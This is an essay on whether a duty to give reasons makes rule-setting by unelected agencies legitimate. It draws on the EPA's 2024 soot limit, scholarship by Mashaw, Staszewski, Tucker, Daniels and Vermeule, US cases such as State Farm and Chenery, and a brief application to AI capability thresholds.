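# Reason-giving duties as a condition of legitimate delegated rule-setting

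## What a reason-giving duty requires, and of whom

In delegated rule-setting, an unelected body makes general rules or thresholds under power that a legislature or government has given it. Environmental agencies set pollution limits this way, and central banks write rules for commercial banks. A reason-giving duty requires such a body to state the reasons for its decisions in a form that others can check and contest.

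Many legal systems impose some version of the duty. Jerry Mashaw's *Reasoned Administration* (2007) compares the American and European versions. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work, requires an agency that issues a binding rule to publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. European treaty law requires regulations to state their reasons. Both requirements apply mainly to acts with legal force, so officials who adopt a threshold only as guidance may not have to explain it to anyone.

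### A limit on soot

The American limit on fine soot, meaning airborne particles no more than about 2.5 micrometres across, is an example of delegated rule-setting. Exposure to these particles is associated with heart attacks and worse asthma (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). In the Clean Air Act, Congress left the number to the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who must set a limit "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety and review it every five years. In December 2020 the Administrator kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In March 2024 a successor, serving a different president, cut it to 9. Industry groups and a coalition of states sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the cut in June 2026 in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental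 Protection Agency* (2026).

Setting a limit on soot involves a judgment that matters to voters, as well as technical work. Soot has no known safe level, so scientists can estimate how much harm comes with 12 micrograms per cubic meter and how much with 9, but someone still has to judge how much harm to tolerate. States whose air breaches the limit must then write plans to cut emissions, and the people and firms who bear the cost of those plans never voted for the person who chose the limit.

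In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, writes that citizens can vote out elected governments that fail, but "we cannot vote out our unelected governors." EPA is a fairly mild case, since the president can dismiss its Administrator. Tucker worries more about bodies, including many central banks, that the law shields from both president and legislature through job security and control of their own budgets. Even for EPA, the electoral link is weak, because a vote for a president expresses a view on many things at once and can hardly be read as support for choosing 9 over 10.

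### Two senses of legitimacy

People who call this a problem of legitimacy may mean either normative or perceived legitimacy. A body has normative legitimacy if its power is justified, so that people have good reason to accept its rules. It has perceived legitimacy if people regard its power as rightful, which researchers measure with surveys and experiments.

A rule-setter can be legitimate without being perceived as legitimate, and vice versa. A central bank that set its rules by tossing a coin might keep the public's trust until people found out. An agency that explained its rules scrupulously might still be loathed in towns where one of them closed a factory. The claim that publishing reasons builds trust is therefore about perceived legitimacy, and only data on attitudes can settle it. Mashaw's own case for the duty is normative. He holds that power exercised without reasons treats citizens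 as objects of the law, which a survey could not refute.

### The four parts of the duty

A full reason-giving duty has four parts: the rationale, the evidence, the answer to objections, and the record of votes and dissent. Congress set out most of these parts for air pollution rules in the Clean Air Act's section on procedure (OpenJurist, *42 USC 7607*).

Who receives an agency's reasons matters as much as what the reasons contain. Mashaw sorts the recipients by their power over the agency. Courts, legislators and superiors stand above it and can make life difficult for officials who don't explain themselves. Officials in other agencies stand beside it and may withhold cooperation. Members of the public and regulated firms stand below it and lack such power, so the law has to give them a right to reasons. Their complaints also help courts and legislators monitor the agency.

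The rationale is the published argument that connects the body's mandate and the evidence to the rule it chose. For soot, EPA set it out in the preamble to its final rule, *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024). In 2020 the Administrator averaged the mean soot levels from the main health studies and got 13.5. The existing limit of 12 was already lower, so he kept it. In 2024 his successor looked instead at the lowest mean in any of the key American studies, 9.3, and set the limit just below it. He had newer studies, including the one that reported 9.3, but he had also changed the method for getting from studies to a limit. The rationale is indispensable because a reader who had only the two limits and the studies could not have discovered that change.

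Once the argument is public, the people it affects can challenge a specific step in it, as industry groups did. EPA had written that a limit as high as 10.7 to 11 would generally keep exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm, and the groups argued that this pointed to 10 rather than 9. EPA explained that it wanted to protect people who live where the soot is thickest, and the judges found that permissible. They were applying arbitrary-and-capricious review, under which US courts set aside agency action not backed by reasoned explanation. The judges said they were not finding that 9 was the only defensible number.

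The record is the evidence and submissions that a body had before it when it made its decision. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must keep a public file, called the docket, containing the data behind a proposed rule, and must summarise how it obtained and analysed them. It may not base the final rule on anything outside the docket. Anyone may copy the documents, so a rival scientist, or someone hired by a trade association, can try to redo the analysis. Judges reviewing the rule work from the same file.

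A document can be in the docket without being public. EPA notes at the top of the soot rule that it withholds some listed items, such as confidential business information. Even an ordinary pollution limit can therefore have a small part of its record closed to the public. This is not a serious problem in the soot case, because the studies that the argument mainly relied on were public.

Outsiders tend to underrate the duty to answer objections. EPA received nearly 700,000 comments on the proposed soot rule, according to *Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. The Act requires EPA to respond to each significant comment. It answered some in the preamble and others in a separate 158-page document, *Responses to Significant Comments on the 2023 Proposed Rule* (2024), where it grouped similar objections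 and replied to each group. Some commenters, for example, complained that EPA's method for judging whether soot causes a disease was vague and fell short of modern standards for reviewing studies. EPA disagreed and pointed to an appendix that sets out its search and screening steps. It also cited a committee of 12 outside experts who examined the method in 2022 and found its basic structure sound, but recommended improvements.

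A commenter can use an agency's written reply to check whether the agency addressed the point or avoided it, and courts use these replies too. Several states claimed that EPA's real aim was to fight climate change, which they said was not a lawful ground for a health standard. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim partly because EPA had already answered it in writing, denying any goal of cutting greenhouse gases through the rule. An agency with a hidden motive could have written the same denial, but the judges also looked for signs of the motive elsewhere in the record and found none. The process also constrains objectors, who, with narrow exceptions, may raise in court only what someone raised with reasonable specificity during the comment period.

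EPA has a single decider, so it had no vote to publish, but his advisers did disagree. The Act gives the Administrator a committee of independent scientists and requires him to explain any important departure from its recommendations. In 2019 the committee split, with a majority for keeping 12. By 2022 it agreed unanimously that 12 was too high but divided over the replacement, with the majority favouring 8 to 10 and the minority 10 to 11. The incoming Administrator had replaced most of the members between the two reviews, so a reader might suspect that the new membership produced the unanimity. The members' positions are on record, so the reader can check. Two members served both times, and one of them had favoured 12 in the first review but changed their mind by the second. Replacing the other members cannot explain that change, though it is only one case.

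When a committee decides, the equivalent is the attributed vote, a published record of how each member voted. One of Tucker's principles, reprinted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, is that independent agencies should decide by a vote of a committee of equal members. If the votes are attributed, legislators can question a member about a particular choice and consider the answer at reappointment. A written dissent gives affected parties an argument against the rule from someone who saw all the evidence.

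Legislators receive the whole package and, unlike the other recipients, can change the mandate itself. Two weeks after EPA published the soot rule, GAO sent the responsible House and Senate committees a report on whether the agency had followed the required steps. The report listed the hearing, the comments and the cost estimates, and noted one budget statute that EPA had not addressed. GAO checked only procedure and left the committees to consider, if they wished, whether 9 was a sensible number.

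### Reasons, openness, consultation and removal

An agency can publish documents without giving its reasons. EPA estimated that an annual limit of 10 would cost $200 million and bring benefits worth between $8.5 billion and $17 billion. It published those figures but said they had played no part in its decision, because the law restricts the use of costs in setting the limit. Without that explanation, a reader would very likely have taken the figures for the reason.

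The timing of reasons also matters, because reasons written for a lawsuit may not be the ones anyone acted on. Mashaw describes *Overton Park*, a 1971 Supreme Court case in which the Secretary of Transportation had decided where an interstate highway would go without saying why at the time. When the decision came to court, officials supplied sworn statements of their reasons, but the justices called these "post hoc" rationalizations and refused to review the decision on that basis.

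Consultation means asking people for their views before deciding. A body can hold hearings and still ignore what it hears, and it can also publish careful reasons without consulting anyone. Mashaw points out that commenters gain some power when consultation and reason-giving are combined, because an agency that has to explain how it dealt with the main issues cannot easily skip the awkward ones.

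Being removable is also different from having to give reasons, as the soot rule shows. A new president took office in January 2025 and installed a new Administrator, and that November EPA asked the court to strike down its own rule. EPA had earlier said it would start work on a replacement, but now it called any future rulemaking "irrelevant." The judges refused the request and upheld the rule on the reasons recorded in 2024. Vargas reads the request as an attempt to avoid the public procedure that a repeal would require. EPA may still repeal the limit, but it would have to publish a rationale and answer objections again. The duty to give reasons is a large part of why a change of leadership was not enough to undo the rule.

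In July 2026 a federal court in California ordered EPA to identify, by 6 February 2027, the areas that breach the new limit, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, a statement from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that litigates on the issue. In August the US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case, Chemnick (2026) reports in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*.

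### AI capability lines

An AI capability line is a stated level of AI ability at which extra safeguards, review or restrictions apply. A line might be set at the level where a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. As with soot, someone has to choose the level on uncertain evidence, and other people bear the consequences. But an epidemiological study of soot can't be used to hurt anyone, while the test results behind a capability line may contain working instructions for an attack, or reveal what an intelligence agency knows and how it found out.

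Classification and hazard are separate obstacles to disclosing evidence. Evidence is classified when the state legally restricts its disclosure on security grounds, a restriction that officials can lift. For example, the cyber capability threshold that determines what counts as a "covered frontier model" under US Executive Order 14409 is classified. Evidence is hazardous when publishing it could help someone cause serious harm, whether or not it is classified. This hazard comes from the content, so officials cannot remove it by declassifying the evidence. A company's transcript of its model explaining how to culture a pathogen could be hazardous even if no government has classified it. Governments could also classify evidence that nobody could use to build a weapon, such as an intelligence estimate of a rival country's AI programme. An outsider with a security clearance can lawfully read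 the estimate, but there may be no comparable arrangement for the transcript, which is held on a private company's servers.

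## Whether giving reasons makes delegated power legitimate

How much the public loses when a rule-setter withholds its evidence depends on what reasons are for. Courts usually give a practical answer. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the US Supreme Court wanted officials to state their reasons so that others could see that the decision rested on the law and on evidence from the hearing. In *Heylens* (1987), the European Court of Justice held that a worker needs an authority's reasons to decide whether to take it to court. Mashaw discusses both cases and finds this answer incomplete, because if reasons only serve hearings and lawsuits, officials don't have to explain decisions that nobody can appeal.

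### Reasons owed to citizens

Mashaw's own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A democracy treats each person as an end in themselves, someone able to reason about how others use power over them.
2. Elections convey what citizens want only vaguely, and statutes leave officials wide discretion. Officials can therefore rarely defend a specific rule as the will of the people.
3. A person who disagrees with a rule can still accept it as legitimate, but only if it makes sense as a plausible piece of rational collective action.
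4. Officials hold their power because of their specialised knowledge, and their explanations are the only evidence that they used it.

He concludes that unelected officials who give no reasons cannot defend their power as democratic, and that people have a right to reasons even where no court would enforce it.

This right would cover people whom the practical view leaves out. A firm that has to obey a rule can usually sue over it, but people who would have benefited from a rule that an agency declined to write often cannot. Mashaw thinks officials owe them an explanation too. He answers the worry that this would swamp officials by quoting Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote in 1972 that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." For decisions that affect many people alike, the European code of good administrative behaviour reduces the work by letting officials send everyone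 a standard statement and give details to those who ask. Ombudsmen and auditors can police the duty where judges would prefer not to intervene.

Mashaw's test for an acceptable rule doesn't by itself require publishing reasons, though. The test is whether someone *can* give reasons why the people under the rule would endorse it, and a rule could pass even if those reasons were kept secret. To establish a duty to publish, Mashaw needs the further claim that citizens are entitled to evaluate official policies and take part in a dialogue about them. I think that claim is right, or at least very hard to give up in a democracy, but the case for publication depends mostly on it when an agency says it has excellent reasons and keeps them secret.

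### A substitute for elections

The legal scholar Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, attacks the electoral link more thoroughly than Mashaw does, and extends the attack to decisions by elected politicians. American judges often defend a policy by saying that voters can punish whoever made it. But voters can do this only if they know about the policy, and most don't. They rely on cues such as the state of the economy in presidential elections or a familiar name in House elections.

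Politicians try to guess how voters would react if they found out, but interest groups can shape that reaction. Staszewski's example is the 2003 federal ban on "partial-birth" abortion, which had no exception for the mother's health. Polls found large majorities against the procedure, but also for legal abortion when the woman's health was in serious danger. A member of Congress who held both views might still have voted for the ban, fearing how an opponent would portray a vote against it.

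If elections don't control specific decisions, something else has to, and Staszewski proposes a requirement to give reasons. The reasons must appeal to the public good, fit the best available evidence, and be ones that free and equal citizens with quite different interests could reasonably accept. He considers a decision legitimate to the extent that such reasons support it. He expects the requirement to discourage officials from serving themselves or their friends, and to make them take minorities into account, since a group's small size matters less when officials have to answer its arguments.

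Staszewski's case against relying on elections is stronger than his case for relying on reason-giving instead. He judges elections by what they achieve in practice, but he defends his standard for reason-giving partly as an aspiration and concedes that it is difficult to say how often officials meet it. Even if elections fail to control specific policies, requiring reasons might not do any better.

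An official who gives bad reasons may also face no consequences. Staszewski replies that courts can strike down a poorly explained decision, that critics can use the explanation to press for a change, and that having to write an explanation disciplines the official. Most of these replies assume an audience with some power. Bernstein (2025), in *Judicial Accountability*, defines accountable officials as those who justify their decisions to others who can evaluate, influence or override them. Under this definition, a body that explains itself to people who can do nothing about its decisions informs them but is not accountable to them.

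Giving reasons may work better alongside elections than in place of them, since voters can hardly punish a government for its reasons if they don't know them. Eidelson, in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, reads two Supreme Court decisions against the Trump administration this way, as judges demanding an explanation to support political accountability.

### Why Tucker wants a mandate first

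Tucker, the former central banker, worries that officials whom voters can't remove will slowly erode trust in the whole system of government. People usually defend these officials by pointing to their expertise. Tucker rejects this defence in his essay for The Regulatory Review, arguing that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician.

He argues that the need to ensure a promise is kept can justify insulation. Voters may want low inflation over the long run, while politicians facing an election are tempted by a short boom. An official with a secure job and a reputation to protect is better placed to resist. This works only if everybody knows what the promise was, so the legislature must set a clear goal after public debate, and others must be able to monitor progress towards it. Insulated officials should not make big choices about who gets what, or about society's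 basic values.

Giving reasons helps others check whether officials are keeping to their mandate. Under the principles that Money and Banking reprints, an independent body should publish in advance how it plans to use its discretion, so that observers can compare each decision with the plan. It should also publish data that let outsiders test its forecasts and cost-benefit analyses afterwards. If politicians give it special approval to set aside its normal constraints in one case, it should disclose this "as soon as is safe to do so." Legislators can then decide whether to keep, amend or end the arrangement.

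Tucker doesn't think courts can make up for a vague statute. Judges can ask whether a body stayed within its powers and acted reasonably. But if the statute forced the body to pick its own goal, judges can't supply the missing public decision about what that goal should be, and they may simply pick one of their own. In *Unelected Power*, a lecture on his book of that name, Tucker (2018) gives the example of American antitrust law, where the statutes are highly vague and judges switched from the Harvard school of competition policy to the Chicago school. American judges explain their rulings at length, but those explanations didn't replace a public decision about the law's goal.

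The soot limit is an awkward case for Tucker. In the lecture, he lists EPA's mandate on air pollutants as vague, and he doubts that Americans agree enough on environmental policy to delegate it to an insulated body. If Congress took away the president's leverage over EPA, he would presumably object to the arrangement even if the preamble to every rule gave excellent reasons for it.

Bank supervision troubles him more. Supervisors insist that they cannot publish a bank's condition because doing so might cause a run, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank has failed. He calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it inconsistent with democratic values. He would keep the files closed but have elected politicians set, or at least approve, how resilient the banking system should be. One way to do this, mentioned in Money and Banking, is to limit how often a crisis on the scale of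 2008 should be expected. Outsiders still could not see the condition of any one bank, but they would know what the supervisors had promised. A clear public standard can only partly make up for secret evidence, because a standard about rare disasters can take decades to test.

### Fair process without agreed principles

Tucker's principles suit fields where the public has broadly settled what it wants. In health care it often hasn't, but someone still has to decide which treatments to fund. Some countries set up national commissions to write principles for rationing, but the principles proved too general to settle actual disputes. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, considers such disagreement normal in a pluralist society. Reasonable people differ over how much priority the sickest should have, and over whether many small benefits can outweigh one large one. He argues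 that since they can't agree on principles, they should look for a process they can all accept as fair.

Daniels and Sabin (2008), in their update *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for such a process:

- **Publicity:** the body is fully transparent about the grounds for its decisions.
- **Relevance:** the decisions rest on reasons that the people with a stake in them can agree are relevant.
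- **Revision:** the body can change a decision in light of new evidence and arguments.
- **Enforcement:** something ensures that the body meets the other three conditions.

The framework helped shape thinking at NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. Of these theories, it comes closest to claiming that giving reasons, in the right setting, is enough for legitimacy, since Daniels and Sabin say that such a process establishes both the legitimacy and the fairness of the result.

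That claim is easier to defend for legitimacy than for fairness. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* illustrates legitimacy with a criminal trial. Someone can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial as legitimate while believing that the jury got it wrong. For fairness, suppose a committee can afford either an expensive drug that would save five people or a cheap one that would spare five thousand people from a year of moderate pain. Every argument on either side is relevant to meeting health needs, so the relevance condition excludes none of them, and the committee still has to choose. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that the framework leaves many such conflicts to intuition and allows individuals to be sacrificed for the sake of groups on the basis of cost-effectiveness calculations.

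Who sits on the committee also matters. Daniels discusses a Canadian study in which a cancer committee had three lay members and a cardiac committee had only one, who was less effective. He thinks anyone designing such a body should take that finding seriously. It suggests that a lone outsider among specialists may do little to check them.

Daniels also writes that there "must be no secrets where justice is involved," because people shouldn't have to accept decisions about their well-being without knowing the grounds. This demand seems to me reasonable for the rationale but too strong for every piece of evidence. Taken literally, it would condemn any body that relied on classified evidence. A body can state its grounds without releasing everything behind them. A hospital committee, for example, doesn't have to publish its patients' records to explain a decision.

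### Necessary, but for whom?

Giving reasons is not sufficient for normative legitimacy. A university department could publish a flawless argument for a soot limit of 8 micrograms and still have no right to impose it. Mashaw treats reasons as an addition to legal authority. Tucker's antitrust example suggests that even legal authority and reasons together may not be enough if the authority was too vague and the choice too large.

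It is less clear that reasons are necessary for legitimacy. Juries in American criminal trials decide without explaining themselves, and legislatures pass statutes without any general duty to say why. Few people call either illegitimate on that ground, though some scholars argue that legislators have a constitutional duty to give reasons, as Staszewski notes. But jurors are ordinary citizens who have heard the evidence in open court, and legislators face the voters. An insulated regulator has neither of these claims to legitimacy, so it depends much more on its explanations. Reasons are probably necessary for such a regulator, but only helpful for a body whose decisions elected politicians can easily reverse.

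Even where reasons are necessary, they don't have to be exhaustive. American and European courts both let an agency pass over minor points as long as it shows how it resolved the main issues of fact and law. In a 1968 case on car parts, D.C. Circuit judges said they did not expect an agency to discuss every fact or opinion submitted to it. They wanted to see which major policy issues had come up and why the agency reacted as it did. A body could meet that standard while withholding some evidence, provided that the missing evidence did not decide a major issue.

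### Insincere reasons and binding ones

Officials can invent reasons after they have made a decision. In *Overton Park*, the highway case, the Supreme Court sent the matter back and allowed the Secretary to prepare formal findings, which the lower court was to view critically. Under *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts don't normally question officials about their thinking if there is an explanation from the time of the decision, unless there are signs of corruption or bad faith. An official who writes a respectable explanation at the time is therefore fairly safe, whatever their actual motive. Courts occasionally reject a stated reason as a pretext.

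Staszewski replies that sincerity matters less than it seems to. Citizens can judge an explanation on its merits without knowing the official's real motives, and a made-up explanation is more likely to have flaws. This seems right for his own theory, in which reasons give people something to contest. It supports Mashaw's theory less well, because someone who receives a cover story is being managed, which is close to what Mashaw complains of when he says that unreasoned power treats people as objects. The reply also depends on critics having access to the evidence, since without it a false explanation may look as good as a true one.

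Giving a reason also binds the person who gives it, at least a little. Staszewski takes this point from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who observes that people usually justify a particular decision by appealing to something more general. They thereby make what Schauer calls a prima facie commitment to decide later cases the same way, which holds unless something outweighs it. EPA, for example, tied its soot limit to the lowest mean level in the key studies. If a new study of the same quality found harm at an average of 7, the same reasoning would support a lower limit, and an Administrator who wanted to stay at 9 would have to explain what was different.

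This is one of the main benefits for people under the rule, who can predict what the agency will do and complain if it treats similar cases differently. But it also gives officials who are still learning a motive to say as little as they can. An official who isn't sure that the lowest mean is the right yardstick might prefer to write that 9 was appropriate "in light of the evidence as a whole," which commits nobody to anything. A legal duty to give reasons can produce many such sentences. Officials would do better to state the principle and what would change it, so that later officials can depart from it openly.

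### When reasons run out

In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, Vermeule (2017) argues that for some choices the reasons demanded of a decider don't exist. He relies on the distinction between risk, where a decider can attach probabilities to the outcomes, and genuine uncertainty, where nobody has any basis for doing so.

One of his cases concerns the flat-tailed horned lizard of the Sonoran desert. The Secretary of the Interior first proposed to list it as a threatened species in 1993, then repeatedly withdrew the proposal, and environmental groups repeatedly got courts to overturn the withdrawals. Richard Murphy, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of short reviews by legal scholars, explains that researchers had estimated lizard numbers by counting droppings, a method everyone came to agree didn't work. The only study that had caught, marked and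 recaught the animals came with its author's warning that the data were sparse. In 2006 the Secretary withdrew the proposal again, partly because lizards persisted across most of their range. A federal appeals court rejected that finding in 2009 for lack of evidence, though there was no good evidence that the lizards were dying out either.

Vermeule separates two kinds of reason. A first-order reason favours one option over another. A second-order reason supports a way of choosing when first-order reasons are lacking, such as keeping to the status quo, following convention or flipping a coin. He thinks courts should accept a decision that rests on second-order reasons alone if the agency has to decide and has looked hard enough for information. His clearest example is the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision on whether a certain product counted as an annuity under federal law. The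 Commission believed that either answer would help competition and that leaving the question open was the worst outcome, so it had a good reason to answer but no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

He also objects to judges who insist that an agency in the dark must assume the worst. Decision theorists often score an option under uncertainty by a weighted mix of its extremes:

value = α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome)

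Here α runs from 0 to 1 and measures pessimism. Another of Vermeule's cases is a laboratory that would handle dangerous pathogens such as the SARS virus. To use illustrative numbers, the laboratory might be worth 20 if nothing escapes, −100 if something does, and 0 if it is not built. The value of building it is then 20 − 120α, positive if α is below one sixth and negative if α is above. Assuming the worst means setting α at 1. Vermeule says that this is as arbitrary as any other value, and that courts should leave the choice to the agency.

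Christopher Walker, replying on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, asks why an agency should make arbitrary choices at all. He would rather the agency gathered the information, explained why no first-order reason was available, and let Congress make the arbitrary choice. He admits that a gridlocked Congress might never decide. I think Walker's suggestion fits choices like the laboratory better than choices like the annuity. How much disaster to risk for a given benefit is a question of values, which Tucker would also send back to elected politicians, while hardly anyone minds who defines an annuity.

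Vermeule's argument leaves much of the duty intact, because an agency can still publish what it looked for, why the search failed and how it then chose. Mashaw asks for a plausible account of rational collective action, and an agency gives one if it explains that it could not tell and so kept the existing rule until the lizards can be counted. The agency can't honestly publish a derivation of its answer. Courts that demand one encourage what Murphy calls a kind of lying, though he wonders, half-seriously, whether the lies might do some good. The harder problem is abuse, because "nobody could know" is a convenient thing for an agency to say, and outsiders can test it only if they can see how hard the agency looked.

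### Reasons that few people can check

Few citizens could follow the statistics behind the soot limit, and fewer would want to. If giving reasons makes a rule legitimate by letting people evaluate it, a rule that only specialists can evaluate might seem legitimate only to them. Staszewski considers a version of this objection, that his theory is elitist, and replies that most people don't have to follow the debate. He argues that officials are accountable if a diverse enough range of people can inform, evaluate and contest the decision, even if most of the electorate pays no attention.

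People rely on experts this way elsewhere in life. A patient who can't read a scan may reasonably rely on a second opinion if the second doctor saw the scan and doesn't work for the first. Tucker similarly argues that power should be delegated to an agency only if there is a relevant community of experts outside it. For soot, industry consultants and environmental groups were on opposing sides, and both could read the docket.

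Staszewski admits that people who lack knowledge and don't take part may find their concerns overlooked. The answer to the objection that ordinary citizens lack expertise also depends on specialists who are outside the agency, hold different views and have access to the evidence. The objection is much more serious where a body keeps its evidence secret, or where nearly everyone who understands the subject works for the body or for the firms it regulates.

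### What experiments can measure

Besides making a moral claim, Daniels and Sabin predict that people affected by a health system's decisions will find them more acceptable if the system gives reasons and lets people challenge them. The 2015 study plan *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* notes that little research had tested this prediction and proposes to audit the decisions of the local bodies that then bought health care in England.

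Experiments on perceived legitimacy give the prediction mixed support. In *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), Jenny de Fine Licht reported that openness about how officials set priorities in health care could make people regard the decisions as less legitimate. Seeing the trade-offs may remind them that someone is going without treatment. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues gave participants written scenarios about decisions in schools. Some described an open process, while in others the deciders met behind closed doors and carefully justified the result afterwards. Both approaches could raise acceptance, but the open process did better only when the deciders behaved much as deliberative theorists would wish.

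In *Can Decision Transparency Increase Citizen Trust in Regulatory Agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2021) had a representative sample of 1,546 people in the Netherlands read about a real regulator choosing between punishing an organisation and showing leniency. Some participants got no information about the decision, while others learned about the process or the rationale. The regulators covered finance, education and health care, and information about the decision significantly raised trust in two of the three. The rationale had a stronger effect only for the education inspectorate. These were enforcement decisions in single cases, so the results may not carry over to general rules.

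The 2014 result suggests that a body with secret evidence could win acceptance through careful explanation, without an open process, but I would be wary of relying on it. Participants in such an experiment can't check whether the explanation is true, and a well-written false one might have worked just as well. The experiments measure whether people accept a decision, not whether they have good reason to. A body that set out to maximise acceptance might learn to hide its hardest trade-offs, which would improve its perceived legitimacy but damage its normative legitimacy.

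Staszewski's claim that giving reasons disciplines officials is partly a claim about psychology, so data can bear on it more than on Mashaw's appeal to respect, which has hardly any factual premises. Staszewski quotes the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. Their review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that this expectation improves judgement only under rather special conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards that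 view, and those who have already committed themselves to a decision tend to hold to it and defend it.

Much of the research took place in laboratories, with participants who had far less at stake than regulators do, but it still casts doubt on a standard feature of rulemaking. An American agency usually asks for comments only after it has publicly committed itself by publishing a proposed rule, so its long replies to objectors may defend the rule more than they reconsider it. The agency's staff might think harder if they knew from the start of drafting that informed critics would examine their reasoning. A small group of outsiders with access to the evidence could fill this role instead of the general public, as long as the staff could not guess what the group wanted to hear.

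## How courts test a published rationale

Federal judges are the critics who matter most to an American agency, because they can send its rule back or strike it down. They read the agency's published explanation and check whether it shows how the evidence supports the rule without skipping anything important, rather than whether they would have chosen the same rule. They have built this test on very little statutory text.

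### One sentence in a statute

The 1946 *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, sets out the duty to state a rule's basis and purpose in one sentence of section 553(c). The sentence doesn't mention evidence, alternatives or replies to critics. Another section requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", without defining either word.

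The sentence about basis and purpose was little used for two decades. Mashaw dates its revival to the late 1960s and early 1970s, when Congress passed laws on car safety, workplaces and pollution that left agencies to decide nearly all the substance. Industries sued, and judges needed something to review. They were wary of ruling on whether a policy was reasonable, because the Supreme Court had got into trouble in the 1930s for striking down New Deal laws on roughly that ground. But judges could demand better reasons without seeming to choose the policy themselves. Mashaw calls this the proceduralization of rationality, and he notes the irony that a supposedly modest form of review may seriously impede regulation.

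### Judged on its own grounds

Before the Act existed, the Supreme Court had already begun to settle whose reasons count. The managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganise the company. Converting those shares would have helped give them more than 10% of the new common stock. The Commission made them surrender the shares at cost instead, relying on what it took to be court-made rules about the duties of directors. In 1943 the justices found no such rules and refused to uphold the order. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result in 1945, but this time it relied on the statute and on its experience of how managers can manipulate a reorganisation. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*

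Under the *Chenery* rule, a court judges an agency's action solely on the grounds the agency invoked, and the agency must state them clearly enough that nobody has to guess. If those grounds are inadequate, the court can't substitute better ones. Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that this is unusual, since courts uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and an appeal court can affirm a ruling that a lower court reached for the wrong reason. He argues that distrust of agency lawyers alone doesn't explain the difference. One explanation that fits the theories of legitimacy above is that Congress gave the agency power so that it would exercise judgment, and a clever argument from its lawyers doesn't show that it did.

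I think the second round was more than a formality, even though the Commission got its way in the end. The first order rested on a mistake about the law, while the second put on record a general principle about managers' conflicts of interest that other companies could read. The Commission would then have to apply that principle to them or explain why it didn't. But *Chenery* gives no lasting protection to people who simply dislike a rule.

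### Airbags and seat belts

The fullest statement of arbitrary-and-capricious review comes from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). A rule normally fails if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
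- reached a view so implausible that neither expertise nor an honest difference of opinion could account for it.

In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to protect front-seat occupants with either airbags or automatic belts, which fasten without any action by the passenger, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. The department's safety agency, NHTSA, expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 it was clear that manufacturers would instead put automatic belts in about 99%, mostly of a type that owners could detach and leave detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use and that the cost of about $1 billion was therefore unreasonable, so it rescinded the whole requirement.

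NHTSA's plainest failure was to overlook an important aspect of the problem. If detachable belts don't work, an obvious remedy is to stop accepting them and require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. Its statement never discussed that option. In court, the industry raised objections to an airbag mandate, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but under *Chenery* the justices could not rely on them because NHTSA had not given them as its own reasons. The justices did not expect an agency to discuss every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to address airbags because the existing standard already allowed them.

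NHTSA also dismissed automatic belts that spool out but don't detach. It treated them like the ignition interlock, an unpopular device that kept a car from starting until the belts were fastened, and wrote that people feared being trapped after a crash. But spooling belts do not stop a car from starting, and in 1978 NHTSA had accepted that they posed no serious problem for getting out. Of NHTSA's arguments, this one came closest to contradicting its own evidence. All nine justices agreed that the agency had to explain its decisions on both airbags and spooling belts.

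The Justices split 5–4 over the detachable belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as much as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars also had interlocks and their buyers were not typical, and the Court left that judgment to the agency. But the majority faulted NHTSA for not discussing the effect of inertia. A manual belt needs fastening on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once someone reattaches it, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, so inertia might raise use considerably. The Supreme Court held that an agency may drop a rule because of serious uncertainty, but can't merely recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it does have and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more.

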